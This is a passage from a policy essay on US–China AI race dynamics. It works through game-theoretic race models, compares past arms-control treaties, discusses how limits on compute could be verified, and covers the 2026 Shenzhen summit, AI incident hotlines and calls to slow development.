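A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − e if another team's AI succeeds, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e is the enmity between the teams. When e is 1, a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster, and when e is 0, a team doesn't care who wins.

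In the simplest case, no team knows anyone's ability, including its own. If a team with safety level s cuts its safety by a tiny amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to the team. But among n equal teams, each has a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case the cut only adds danger. The gain equals the loss when s × e/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(e × n), up to a maximum of 1. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and a μ of 1.5, each team chooses a safety level of 0.75, and the chance of disaster is 25 per cent.

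The table gives the chance of disaster when μ is 1.5, worked out from the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues.

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's ability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows every team's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 70% | 75% | 75% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 40% | 58% | 54% |

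More information makes the race more dangerous in this model, a result that surprised Armstrong and colleagues. A team that knows it is weak drops precautions because it has little chance otherwise. If everyone knows everyone's ability, the leader drops precautions whenever the second team is close behind. Teams that know neither their own ability nor anyone else's have to choose as if they were average. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the situation in 2013, when nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. In 2026 developers publish test results within days of releasing a model, so each has a fair idea of where the others stand.

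More teams usually make a race more dangerous, because each has less chance of winning safely. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 count of 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns, but very few of the projects could afford to train the most advanced models. More teams don't add danger when each team knows only its own ability and ability matters much more to winning than cutting corners does. Only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals.

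Less enmity either reduces the danger or leaves it unchanged. Roussel and colleagues find a similar effect when the winner's advantage is smaller, and Tan finds one when the winner has to share the prize. A government that wants its rival to slow down should therefore try to make coming second less frightening, whereas American talk of global dominance makes it more frightening.

The percentages depend heavily on μ, which nobody can measure, so they are not forecasts. If μ were 4, meaning that ability mattered far more than skipping precautions, the 50 per cent in the first row would fall to about 8 per cent.

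### Slowing down while watching the rival

Teams in *Racing to the Precipice* choose once and cannot react to each other. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that can change speed at any time. They think their results might also apply to the United States and China. The paper responds to a call by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, to slow AI development so that safety research could catch up. Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk, who lead rival developers, soon voiced support for the call.

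In this model, safety research advances steadily, but more slowly than AI can at full speed. There is no risk while the more advanced firm's AI stays within what safety research can handle. Once it goes beyond that, a disaster could end both firms' profits at any moment.

A numerical example shows when restraint can last. Suppose that developing at full speed raises a state's yearly gains by 20 per cent a year, that a rival doing the same lowers them by 10 per cent, and that safety research moves at half of full speed. If both states race instead of keeping to the safe pace, each gains an extra half of 20 − 10, or 5 per cent a year. But if the rival will race anyway, its progress does the same harm whatever the first state does. A state that slows to the safe pace then gives up half of 20, or 10 per cent a year. The outcome depends on how these two figures compare with the yearly risk of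 disaster, which this example keeps constant once AI has outrun safety:

- Below 5 per cent, the states cannot settle at the safe pace, because either would gain by racing.
- Between 5 and 10 per cent, they can settle at the safe pace or at full speed, as in a stag hunt.
- Above 10 per cent, constant racing is no longer stable, because a leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival doesn't.

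Tan would not expect the last result. It arises because the danger depends on the most advanced system, so a leader that slows down makes both sides safer until its rival catches up.

A state that slows down can also lose little. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader that slows until its rival catches up and then races again ends up only about 1.5 per cent worse off than if it had raced from the start. The example assumes a fairly high risk, which keeps the loss small, and nobody in the model can use a lead to dominate a rival. A government that feared domination would expect to lose far more.

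A pause is easier to sustain if it starts before AI gets far ahead of safety research. After that point, the leader keeps racing even under the strategy that Fudenberg and Koh designed to encourage restraint, because waiting for safety to catch up would take too long.

Secrecy makes restraint harder in Fudenberg and Koh's model because a state needs to notice that its rival has sped up and respond before the rival has a large lead. When the risk is moderate, restraint lasts only if a state cannot hide its progress for too long. In the older model from *Racing to the Precipice*, ignorance made the race safer because a team with more information could tell how far it had to cut corners to win. Governments would therefore benefit most from seeing how fast a rival is moving, but they could hardly learn that without also learning how capable it is.

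### AI or human enhancement

So far the only choice considered has been how fast to develop AI. In *Outlook into the future of warfare with innovation race regarding human enhancement*, a chapter in a book from Austria's National Defence Academy, Klerx (2025) asks how two powers would divide their research budgets between AI and human enhancement. In the model, a power wins a prize in either field if it leads its rival there by more than a set margin. Klerx warns that each power may overspend because it fears the other's advantage, and compares this to a prisoner's dilemma.

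He gives no worked example, but the formula is easy to test with simple numbers. Suppose each power spends its whole budget of 1, so costs are equal and can be ignored. Progress equals spending, and a power needs a lead of more than 0.5 to win. The prize is 6 for AI and 2 for enhancement.

If both powers put their whole budgets into AI, neither leads and both get 0. Either could then switch its whole budget to enhancement, lead there by 1 and get 2. Its rival would lead in AI by 1 and get 6, but the formula does not count a rival's gain as a loss. Neither could then do better by changing, because the power in enhancement cannot overtake a rival that spends everything on AI, and the power in AI already has the larger prize. Under this formula, then, the rivals specialise instead of racing each other in AI.

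(They could also both split their budgets evenly, since neither could then get more than 0.5 ahead in either field. But Klerx thinks it more realistic that larger investments bring disproportionate returns. If progress equalled the square of spending, an even split would give 0.25 in each field, and a rival that spent everything on AI would lead there by 0.75.)

Klerx describes fear of the other side's advantage in words but leaves it out of the payoffs. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) includes it by subtracting the rival's capability, multiplied by a "rivalry coefficient", from a state's own. The same idea can fix Klerx's formula. Let k be the share of a rival's prize that a power counts as its own loss. Switching from AI to enhancement is then worth 2 − 6k instead of 2, so it is stable for both powers to put everything into AI once k is at least 1/3. If k is 1, switching is worth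 −4, and both powers stay in AI even though neither gets anything from it.

The smaller the prize for enhancement, the less rivalry it takes for both powers to concentrate on AI. If brain-machine interfaces and other enhancements offer armies as little as the present evidence suggests, the prize is close to zero and so is the required k, which means hardly any hostility would be enough.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* concludes that competition locks the world into a dangerous race. But the payoff in its model depends only on the two sides' capabilities and includes no loss from a disaster. Since the reason to pause is to avoid a disaster, pausing is bound to look like a mistake in this model.

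### Where the payoffs come from

Models like these can show that a conclusion does not follow from its premises. They show, for example, that a state can rationally stop while its rival races, and that the prospect of disaster, however terrible, will not always deter a race. But small changes to the assumed value of superintelligence to the United States or China can reverse a model's conclusion about whether to race, and the models cannot establish that value. Most also treat each state as one person with fixed aims, though Roussel and colleagues admit that an American president facing an election may care more about the next few years than about the country's long-term interest.

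The most important of the disputed numbers is the 0 for a state that holds back while its rival races, which means that the loser keeps nothing of value. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) question whether the winner could dominate the loser completely. If the loser kept its nuclear deterrent and most of its trade, its payoff might be 2.5 instead of 0. Holding back against a rival that races would then be better than racing too, which gives 2. If the risk of disaster were also above 1/15, holding back would be better whatever the rival did.

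A game cannot establish whether 0 or 2.5 is closer to the truth, because that depends mainly on whether nuclear weapons would still protect a state from a rival with superintelligence. Fearon believes they would, but Aschenbrenner does not.

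## Whether agreements between rivals can hold

A government that would hold back if its rival did needs a way to check that the rival is holding back. This checking is called verification. Rivals have sometimes used satellites, sometimes watched each other's shipyards, and sometimes had no verification at all. Four older treaties, on battleships, missile defences, biological weapons and blinding lasers, show when restraint lasted and when it didn't.

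### Treaties that held and treaties that failed

In 1922 the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy signed a treaty in Washington that limited their battleships. The three largest navies accepted total tonnages in the ratio 5:5:3, and with a few exceptions all five countries agreed to start no new battleships for ten years. The treaty had no inspectors, but each country told the others the size of its new warships. A battleship also took about three years to build in a yard that foreign attachés could watch, so no country could have hidden a new fleet.

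The race in battleships stopped, but the navies began to compete in cruisers, because the treaty limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons but didn't limit how many a country could have. Some countries also cheated on the weight. When the Italian cruiser Gorizia put into Gibraltar for repairs in 1936, British dockyard staff found that it was well over the limit. A few overweight cruisers did little to change the balance at sea.

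The limit on Japan's fleet relative to America's damaged the treaty more than cheating did. Japanese planners assumed that a fleet crossing the Pacific to attack them would need to be at least 50 per cent stronger than their own. With 70 per cent of American strength, Japan would face a fleet 1.43 times (1/0.7) as strong as its own, which was below that threshold. The treaty allowed Japan only 60 per cent, which made the American fleet 1.67 times as strong and put it above the threshold. Japan accepted the lower figure partly because the United States and Britain promised not to strengthen their bases in much of the western Pacific, but many of its naval officers never stopped resenting it. In December 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave, and the treaty lapsed two years later.

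The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 limited American and Soviet defences against long-range missiles to two sites each, and later to one. Each side feared that if it built a defence, the other would build more missiles to get through it, and neither had a defence that worked well. Both checked compliance by satellite and promised not to interfere with each other's satellites. In 1983 the Americans found a large radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, far from the borders where the treaty allowed new early-warning radars. The Soviet government denied the violation for years, then admitted it in 1989 and took the radar down. The United States left the treaty in 2002, when it worried more about a few missiles from a country like North Korea than about a race with Russia.

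The Biological Weapons Convention, also signed in 1972, bans the development and stockpiling of biological weapons but has no inspections. The Soviet Union was one of the treaty's three depositaries, yet it greatly expanded its weapons programme soon after signing. Much of the work took place at Biopreparat, a network of institutes that posed as civilian research centres. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only when one of its senior scientists defected in 1989. Some Soviet officials had assumed that the Americans were cheating too, although President Nixon had ended the American programme in 1969. Neither side could have proved that it was complying, because a vat for growing anthrax looks much like one for making vaccine.

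The 1995 protocol on blinding lasers has mostly held, even though it has no inspections and a laser is far easier to hide than a battleship. Armies had little need to blind enemies they could shoot, and no government wanted its own soldiers blinded. The Pentagon cancelled one of its laser projects in the same month that states adopted the ban. Few armed forces had bought such weapons by then, so most had none to give up.

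| Treaty | Could a rival see a violation in time? | Would cheating have paid? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battleships, 1922 | Yes, years before a ship was ready | Yes, if nobody noticed | It held until Japan left at the end of 1936 |
| Missile defences, 1972 | Yes, by satellite | Not much, because the defences worked badly | It held for 30 years, with one serious violation, until the United States left |
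| Biological weapons, 1972 | Hardly at all | Soviet leaders thought so | The Soviet Union broke it for the rest of its existence |
| Blinding lasers, 1995 | Hardly at all | Not much | It has mostly held |

These four cases suggest that a treaty can survive without inspection if cheating gains little, and can limit a valuable weapon if a rival would notice cheating in time to respond. They are too few to show how often treaties succeed. The Biological Weapons Convention met neither condition, at least in Soviet eyes. The Washington treaty counts against the realist claim that states give up only weapons they do not want, since battleships were the most prized weapons of their day. The governments that limited them feared the cost of another naval race, and the superpowers feared an endless missile race. Both treaties on visible weapons ended when one party came to fear something else more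 than an arms race.

### What an AI treaty could count

Training the most advanced models takes tens of thousands of specialised chips. Each uses very roughly 1.4 kilowatts including cooling, so a site with 100,000 chips draws about 140 megawatts, as much as a small city. Satellites can see its buildings, cooling equipment and power lines. A site with 1,000 chips draws 1.4 megawatts and could be inside an ordinary factory. A limit on very large data centres would therefore be about as easy to check as the limit on missile-defence radars, but a limit on small ones would be hard to check, more like the ban on biological weapons.

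Better software would gradually turn the first kind of limit into the second. Suppose the number of chips needed to train a given model halves every year. A model that takes 100,000 chips today would take 12,500 in three years and about 3,100 in five. A treaty would have to lower its limit every year to keep prohibiting the same models, and rivals would have to agree on each reduction.

Inspectors would also need to know what the chips were doing. Researchers have proposed a partial solution:

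1. Each country declares its large data centres and the chips in them.
2. The chips regularly save a fingerprint of the model they are training.
3. The owner keeps the code and data that produced it.
4. Inspectors choose a few moments at random and repeat that part of the calculation.
5. If the result does not match the fingerprint, the chips were doing something the owner had not declared.

Both sides would have to trust that the chips keep accurate records. An inspector who can repeat part of a training run may also learn how the model works, and the method does not cover chips that a country never declared.

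American export controls make China's computing power harder to count from outside, because they push Chinese companies towards domestic processors. The US government has a record of the Nvidia chips it has approved for Chinese companies, but no such record of the chips that Chinese factories make.

Even good inspections might be too slow. Suppose a country has 100 large data centres and breaks the rules in five of them. If inspectors visit ten at random each year and always recognise a violation, their chance of finding one is about 42 per cent in the first year and 80 per cent within three years. That would have been fast enough for battleships, which took three years to build. But a country only months behind in AI could overtake its rival before the inspectors found anything.

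A finished model is harder to control than the data centre that trained it. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, fits on a portable drive. A country could let inspectors watch it dismantle a data centre and still keep copies of the models trained there.

An AI treaty would also need to set a ratio. The present ratio in computing power, about 16 to 1 in America's favour, is much more lopsided than the one Japan resented. A freeze would make the American lead permanent, while equal limits would require American companies to shut down most of their chips. China already objects to a similar imbalance in nuclear weapons. On 19 November 2026 Trump, Xi and President Putin of Russia declared in Shenzhen that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", and agreed to a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. But *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive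 momentum in ties* (2026), a report in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, said that three-way negotiations would be neither fair nor realistic for now, because China's arsenal is so much smaller than the other two.

All this makes a treaty to prevent superintelligence much harder than the Washington treaty. It would have to limit something that might be more valuable than any battleship, and a government that suspected cheating might have only months to react. Fear of losing control of the technology is the main thing in the treaty's favour, but only if both governments share that fear.

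### Brain-machine interfaces and the medical disguise

An inspector who found brain implants in a Chinese military hospital would learn very little, since injured soldiers need them too. Mantellassi and Madziwa point out that medicine is still the main field for neurotechnology, and that companies also increasingly sell it to consumers, for example in meditation headbands. The same problem made Biopreparat so hard to identify.

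States are much less tempted to cheat, however, because current implants offer healthy soldiers little benefit. Interfaces resemble blinding lasers in that respect, and a narrow ban could hold without inspections as long as the benefit stays small.

Mantellassi and Madziwa think a new treaty would be premature and instead look at where neurotechnology overlaps with existing controls and negotiations. They cover export controls, talks on the security of information technology, and the rules and talks on conventional weapons, autonomous weapons and military AI.

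Export controls are the quickest to introduce, because a government can impose them alone. In October 2021 the US Commerce Department asked companies and researchers whether it should restrict exports of brain-computer interfaces, two months before it restricted sales to the Chinese military's medical academy. But China approved an implant for sale before the United States did, so it can make its own. Controls on components would also slow treatment for patients. The Wassenaar Arrangement, the main international group that coordinates export controls on dual-use goods, would struggle to add new ones, because it works by consensus and Russia is a member while China is not.

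The talks on information technology could cover the hacking of implants, since an implant that connects to a network is a computer. States have already accepted a voluntary norm against damaging each other's critical infrastructure in peacetime, and they could extend it to medical implants without agreeing on what counts as a military implant. This would protect patients, but a soldier's implant would still be a target in war.

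A binding rule on weapons is more promising. States have discussed autonomous weapons for years under the convention that bans blinding lasers, and they could add a ban on firing weapons directly through a brain-computer interface. Mantellassi and Madziwa sort devices by whether they sense brain activity, stimulate the brain or connect it to a machine. A rule based on those categories would be too broad, because a device for a paralysed patient would fall into the same category as one for a drone pilot. The laser ban avoided this problem by being narrow. The best time to agree on a narrow rule is before armed forces depend on the devices.

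### From Geneva to Shenzhen

The United States and China have never come close to a treaty on AI. They began discussing its dangers at a high level in 2023, when Presidents Biden and Xi met in Woodside, California. The following year both countries sent delegations to Geneva. Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned to export controls. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, thought Beijing naturally saw any American proposal to limit a technology as a trap.

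When they met in Peru that November, the two presidents did agree that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither government can check whether the other is keeping this promise. It may hold anyway, because a leader whose country's weapons can survive a first strike gains little from letting a machine make that decision. The promise also leaves a lot out, since it still allows software to recommend a nuclear response.

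Sullivan urged the incoming Trump administration to continue the talks, but it showed little interest until Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed both governments in spring 2026. In September, American and Chinese officials discussed AI at economic and trade consultations, which the Chinese side called candid and constructive (Zhang (2026), in *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*). Treasury Secretary Bessent used these meetings to press for an incident channel. But officials who also negotiate over tariffs and chips will be tempted to trade safety measures for concessions on them.

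The September summit in Washington ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking*, 2026). Late that night, the White House published a fact sheet. It announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, which would next meet by November, and a channel for reporting incidents (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). It did not explain what would count as an incident. The United States and China also agreed to speed up work on crisis communication between their armed forces (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026).

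On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides to use the dialogue to set up the channel and to exchange good practice in testing advanced models before release and in keeping human judgment "firmly in command" of the technology. He also warned that there should be "no illusions" about their differences (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

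It is still unclear whether the November round took place. Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November, but public accounts of the summit do not describe a separate session of the dialogue or any exchange of testing methods. Their meeting lasted about an hour and also covered trade, Taiwan and Iran.

#### What came out of Shenzhen

The main result, which Bessent described in a television interview the next day, was an understanding that humans should be involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that this understanding was not in any written statement, and the Chinese account mentioned no limits on military systems.

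Nobody has said what human involvement would mean. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech report, asks whether a commander could approve a whole operation or would have to confirm each strike. If an officer approved an operation and software then chose 200 targets, a human would have been involved only once, but both governments could claim to have kept their word. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that the governments have yet to decide which operations are important enough to be covered or how to monitor compliance.

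This promise will be harder to keep than the one about nuclear weapons, because a navy could gain an advantage in battle by secretly dropping the human check. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that China's military wants AI so that it can act faster than its enemies. He thinks commanders will rely on AI recommendations in wartime unless someone defines in advance which decisions people must make.

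Trump went further at a press conference on 20 November, saying that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" because superintelligence "may be too super". This was a change of tone, since he had long argued that rules would help China win. But he gave no details of what the guardrails would be or when the two countries would negotiate them, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

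#### Chips in the way

Three days before the leaders met, the Commerce Department issued its rule against renting advanced chips to Chinese companies abroad. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected (Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026), and the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. Beijing has powerful ones. It had banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, metals used in electronics and weapons, and its suspension of that ban was due to expire later that month (The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*). The wider trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027 (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

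China brought up export controls in Geneva in 2024 and was still complaining about them in Shenzhen. In Beijing's view, the United States is asking for help with risks that American companies create while it denies China the means to catch up. Cui Fan, a trade economist in Beijing, told Global Times that Washington seems to want to manage the risks jointly without giving up its technological advantage. Bessent more or less agreed, saying that cooperation on military safeguards would not stop either country from seeking an advantage and that American laboratories had to keep their lead.

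The dispute has not prevented modest agreements, since the incident channel survived the new chip rule. It would be a much greater obstacle to a limit on computing power, because China would be very unlikely to accept a cap while the United States was also restricting its chip supply. In principle, the United States could offer looser chip controls if China accepted inspections, much as the promise about Pacific bases was part of the bargain in 1922. But selling China the chips first would reduce the American lead before anyone had tested whether the inspections worked.

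### Calls to slow down

Support for slowing AI development grew in 2026, mostly in the United States, and went beyond Dario Amodei and the rival developers who had backed his call for a slower pace. On 22 November Alexandr Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that it was "hard to imagine" humanity keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than people. This was a sharp change from his earlier "AI war" advertisement. Wang asked researchers to leave the "default path" but did not call for a pause. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, shared his essay and called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence.

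Trump refuses to slow down AI development. In Shenzhen he called the technology "almost completely good", and back in Washington he told American communities to demand payment from data centres rather than block them, although voters from both parties had opposed unrestricted construction at the midterm elections. In May Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, saw almost no support among American policymakers even for formal talks with China on governing AI, because they thought the winner of the race would take everything.

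China has its own reasons to be wary of a joint slowdown. If only American companies are trying to build AGI, Beijing can argue that it is up to the Americans to stop. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department under Biden and took part in the Geneva talks, doubts that China is as uninterested in AGI as it claims. He thinks it is behind because it lacks computing power. American negotiators also worry that China will plead weakness to win concessions, as many in Washington believe it did when it joined the World Trade Organization.

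A more modest step would be to agree on what the dangers are. In March 2024 Chinese and Western scientists met in Beijing and proposed shared red lines, such as AI that copies or improves itself without human approval, or that helps people make weapons of mass destruction. In September 2025 Chinese standards officials published a framework that grades AI risks and includes loss of human control, the danger that the Chinese delegation had reportedly dismissed in Geneva. Neither binds a government, but an incident channel will need definitions like these. The two governments do not use the same name for the technology. The White House said in September that both had agreed to call it "super intelligence", but the Chinese account of the November meeting still used the term "artificial intelligence".

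### What a hotline can prevent

Washington and Moscow set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis had shown how slowly their messages travelled. In June 1967, during Israel's war with Egypt and other Arab states, Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the USS Liberty. President Johnson used the hotline to tell Soviet leaders that the American aircraft heading for the area were going to help the ship. Without that message, Moscow might have thought the aircraft were joining the war.

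An AI channel could do the same for an accident. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects it to cover events that cause serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson told VOA that news of an incident affecting nuclear command should reach both leaders quickly.

The value of a message depends on how easy it would be to lie. Suppose Chinese engineers find an American AI agent in their power grid, and Chinese leaders think an accident and an attack are equally likely. Suppose also that Washington would report 60 per cent of real accidents, not knowing about the rest, and would falsely claim an accident in 20 per cent of deliberate attacks.

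- If a message arrives, the probability of an accident rises to 0.6/(0.6 + 0.2), or 75 per cent.
- If no message arrives, it falls to 0.4/(0.4 + 0.8), or about 33 per cent.

If the Americans also had to hand over hard-to-fake records, and this cut false claims to 5 per cent, a message would raise the probability to about 92 per cent. But a channel has a drawback even when both sides use it honestly, because silence begins to suggest guilt. If the Americans did not notice an accident, and so sent no message, Beijing would be more alarmed than if no channel existed.

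Governments can reduce that danger by learning of accidents sooner. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the American companies that signed a voluntary accord with the Trump administration have agreed to form internal teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December 2026 to monitor the safety of their models. They also agreed to announce controls meant to stop models from accessing computer systems in unexpected ways. The teams and auditors are the people most likely to notice an incident that Beijing should hear about. But their job under the accord is to check on the company, and a firm may hesitate to report a failure that its government will pass on to a rival. Paul Triolo, the consultant on Chinese technology policy, thinks the channel will last only if it protects such sensitive information.

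A crisis hotline works only if someone answers it. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister refused to take a call from his American counterpart. Chinese officials may think that quick conversations let the Americans take risks without facing the consequences. Using the hotline regularly for minor incidents would help, because a call during a crisis would then be routine and the officials would know each other. Even so, a call takes minutes at best, and two automated defence systems near Taiwan could exchange fire before anyone picked up the phone.

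A hotline cannot prevent a war that one side has decided to fight. Chinese leaders might understand American intentions and still attack American data centres because they believed that an American superintelligence would soon leave them powerless. To prevent such an attack, Washington would need to make a promise that would still bind it after it became stronger, and Beijing would need a way to check that Washington was keeping that promise.
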